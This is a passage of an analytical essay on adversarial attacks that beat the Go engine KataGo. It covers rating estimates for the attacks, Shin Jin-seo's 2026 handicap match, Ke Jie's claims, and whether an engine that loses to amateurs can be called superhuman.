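| Latest without search, which won 27 of 3,200 games against the previous entry | −823 | 2,738 |

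Without search, Latest has an estimated rating of 2,738, about the level of a weak professional. Searching with 8 visits adds 325 points to that estimate, bringing it to 3,063, which is in the world's top 500. Searching with 512 visits adds 1,762 points to the no-search estimate, bringing it to 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human.

The 400 points at the start are the least certain step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a record of 20 wins and no losses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the win rate is above 83%, or about 277 points. Two of the four opponents also ranked only 23rd and 30th in the world. But even if ELF OpenGo's prototype had only been equal to the best human, Latest with 512 visits would still be at 4,100 and should win about 81% of its games against that player.

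A second weakness is that the gains from search were measured in games between KataGo networks. These networks share a training history, so the gains may be smaller against a person who plays differently.

Ranks on the KGS server provide an independent check on the strength of Latest without search. Three bots there used a slightly older KataGo network without search, and their ranks fell among those of strong European players. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network was roughly as good as a top-100 European player. Europe's top professional had a rating of 2,979 on Go Ratings, so 2,738 is about right for such a player. Wang and colleagues warn that KGS ranks are unreliable because people concentrate less there than in tournaments, some of them cheat with engines, and they can play a bot repeatedly until they learn its habits, while the bot never adapts.

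These ratings show which of the attacks beat a superhuman opponent:

| Engine | Estimated rating | Attack | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest, no search | 2,738 | Pass | 99.9% |
| Latest, 8 visits | 3,063 | Pass | 88% at best |
| Latest, 4,096 visits | above 4,500 | Cyclic | 97.3% |
| KataGo's December 2023 network, 512 visits | above 3,951 | Gift | 91% |
| Transformer engine, 65,536 visits | 3,974 | Cyclic | 78% |

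The pass attack stops working at 32 visits, well before Latest reaches the level of the best professionals. The cyclic attack works far above that level, and an error of a few hundred points in the scale would not change this. The transformer engine is closer to that level. Tseng and colleagues based its rating on the same estimate of 2,738, so if the chain is 400 points too high, their engine is weaker than the best professionals.

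### The attackers' own level

The Go novice on the research team who beat the pass attacker by more than 250 points also won both published games against the cyclic attacker, but by only 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The cyclic attacker seems to be better at ordinary Go than the pass attacker, though still weak. Its rank of about 17 kyu after a month on KGS is consistent with this.

The attacker's rank on KGS may also be too low because people there could have learned its habits. A more serious objection is that the attacker chose its moves as if these people would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of the opponent would not have helped much, because the attackers do badly even against some other KataGo checkpoints.

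When the pass attacker played Latest with 8 visits, giving it a better model of its opponent by simulating the victim's search raised its win rate from 15% to 88%, a gain of about 640 Elo points. GNU Go, which ranks several levels above the cyclic attacker on KGS, is about 2,068 points weaker than Lee Sedol. The same gain would still leave the cyclic attacker more than 1,400 points below Lee.

### A circle that ratings cannot describe

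The cyclic attacker's results give it two incompatible ratings. It won 97.3% of its games against Latest with 4,096 visits, an engine rated above 4,500. That win rate puts the attacker about 623 points higher, at over 5,100, which would make it far stronger than any human. But its games against people put it more than 2,000 points below Lee Sedol. The two ratings differ by over 3,000 points, so no single rating can predict its results.

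The estimate for Latest still has some value, because its chain of comparisons includes only professionals and engines that try to play well against anybody. Transitivity can hold fairly well among such players even if it fails for a program that trained against a single opponent.

Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) among players of similar skill. Circles are common at middling levels, where one crude plan beats another, and become rarer as skill increases. If Go fits this picture, self-play should become more reliable as an engine improves, because a network that beats its earlier versions will usually beat other players at their level too. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret the argument as implying that comparisons involving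 an engine as strong as KataGo will be mostly transitive, which the cyclic attack contradicts.

The results are consistent with the spinning top theory if the attacker doesn't count as a skilled player, because its wins then don't show skilled players beating one another in a circle. But this reading makes the theory much less reassuring, since an engine's users want to know whether it will beat every opponent, not only skilled ones. The top also narrows to a point only at perfect play, and an engine that can lose a 50-stone group it could easily have saved is not very close to perfect play.

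### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo is the best recent evidence about ordinary play. Shin lost the first game on 17 July and won the next two on 19 and 21 July, by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

Korean and Chinese reports differ about the handicap. 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽* (2026) says the handicap in the match changes with the results, which would normally have given Shin a third stone after he lost the first game. But the handicap stayed at two stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports two stones for the second game, 观察者网 reports two for the third, and a photo caption in 강's *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (2026) calls the whole series a two-stone match.

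The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours against KataGo's 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) adds that KataGo could not calculate during Shin's turns and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. KataGo could still do a lot of search in 20 seconds. At the 6,500 visits per second that a forum user measured on a single RTX 4070, it would complete about 130,000 visits, although a larger network would be slower.

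Shin appears to have won by playing good Go. In the first game, KataGo's opening surprised him so much that he wanted to ask for a restart. A slightly inaccurate push at move 90 forced him to attack a white group in the centre. The attack failed, and he lost a large group of his own. In the second game, he played the Flying Dagger. Some engines misplay this opening, but according to 羊城晚报, he chose it because the long sequence fills much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to recover the roughly 17 points that two stones are worth. In the third game, he avoided fights, turned a strong position at the top and in the centre into territory, and counted the score repeatedly until the end.

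None of these accounts mentions a looped group, and the scores make a cyclic attack very unlikely. Capturing such a group usually changes the score by around a hundred points, but Shin's lead shrank in both his wins.

羊城晚报 also says that professionals avoid fighting KataGo because, when it leaves an unsettled group alone, they can be almost certain it has an answer ready. This is a sensible assumption in ordinary play. In the cyclic attack, however, KataGo leaves a threatened group alone without having an answer, and loses the group. A professional who trusts the engine's judgment might therefore never try the attack.

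The match is consistent with KataGo being superhuman in ordinary play. Shin, the world's best player, won two of the three games, but he received a two-stone handicap and extra time. According to 观察者网, KataGo's earlier two-stone games against professionals had been overwhelmingly one-sided, and many in the Go world thought one win would be a success for Shin. Three games are too few to measure the gap, and there is no reliable way to convert two stones at this level into Elo points.

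### Ke Jie's remark

A month after the match, Ke Jie claimed that people can beat the best engines by playing dumb, even when the engine has nine extra stones. That claim goes much further than Shin's result.

According to 三言财经, Ke attributed these wins to a bug in the engines, not to human strength. He said the person plays chaotic moves and the engine follows along until it is worn down. Ke, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, added that he would certainly have won had he known about the bug.

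The report opens with the claim that Ke himself has found a way to beat AlphaGo, but in his explanation he credits other people. His description closely matches the research of 2022 and 2023, including Pelrine's win against a bot with nine handicap stones, so he was probably retelling those results. Without a game record or an engine version, his remark is not evidence about the networks of 2026. No one can test what he says about AlphaGo either, because DeepMind retired it from competition after its match with him.

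### The dispute over "superhuman"

People who discussed the attacks disagreed about whether an engine that loses to an amateur can be superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* answers no in its title. One side of the dispute judges an engine by its results against the people who normally play it, and the other by its worst result against anyone. If $u(v,h)$ is the share of games that engine $v$ wins against opponent $h$, the two measures are

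$$\operatorname{average}_{h}\, u(v,h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{h}\, u(v,h) .$$

An engine can have a very high average win rate and still do very badly against opponents who know its weakness. Suppose it wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against people who know the cyclic attack. If one opponent in a hundred knows the attack, the engine still wins about 98% of its games. This helps explain how KataGo could play on public servers for years before anyone noticed how serious the flaw was.

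The best argument for using the average is that the other standard is too strict. Only perfect play is safe against every possible opponent, so no engine would count as superhuman until it had in effect solved Go. One commenter on the essay objected to the word "unsolved" in its original title for a similar reason, since an engine can be superhuman without solving the game. Human champions might fail the stricter test too. The essay's author had compared learning the attack to preparing for the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with a computer. The same commenter replied that if someone could consult a simulation of Carlsen millions of times, train a program against it, and then beat Carlsen with what the program had found, it would be debatable who had really won.

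The case for counting every opponent rests on the author's point that players win by knowing things their opponents don't. A win counts the same whether that knowledge comes from a computer, a friend or an opening book the opponent hasn't read. Go is a contest, so opponents are free to look for whatever works. The comparison with Carlsen also overlooks that he would notice something was wrong after a loss or two and change his play, whereas the KataGo bot on KGS lost 14 of 15 games to the same person using the same plan.

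Average results are the better measure of "superhuman", because they are what ratings measure and what most people mean when they compare players. An engine that is superhuman on average can still lose to a person, but news coverage of Shin's match often confused being superhuman with being unbeatable. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully credits Shin with the first win in an official game and notes his two-stone handicap. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten KataGo without a handicap more than three years earlier.
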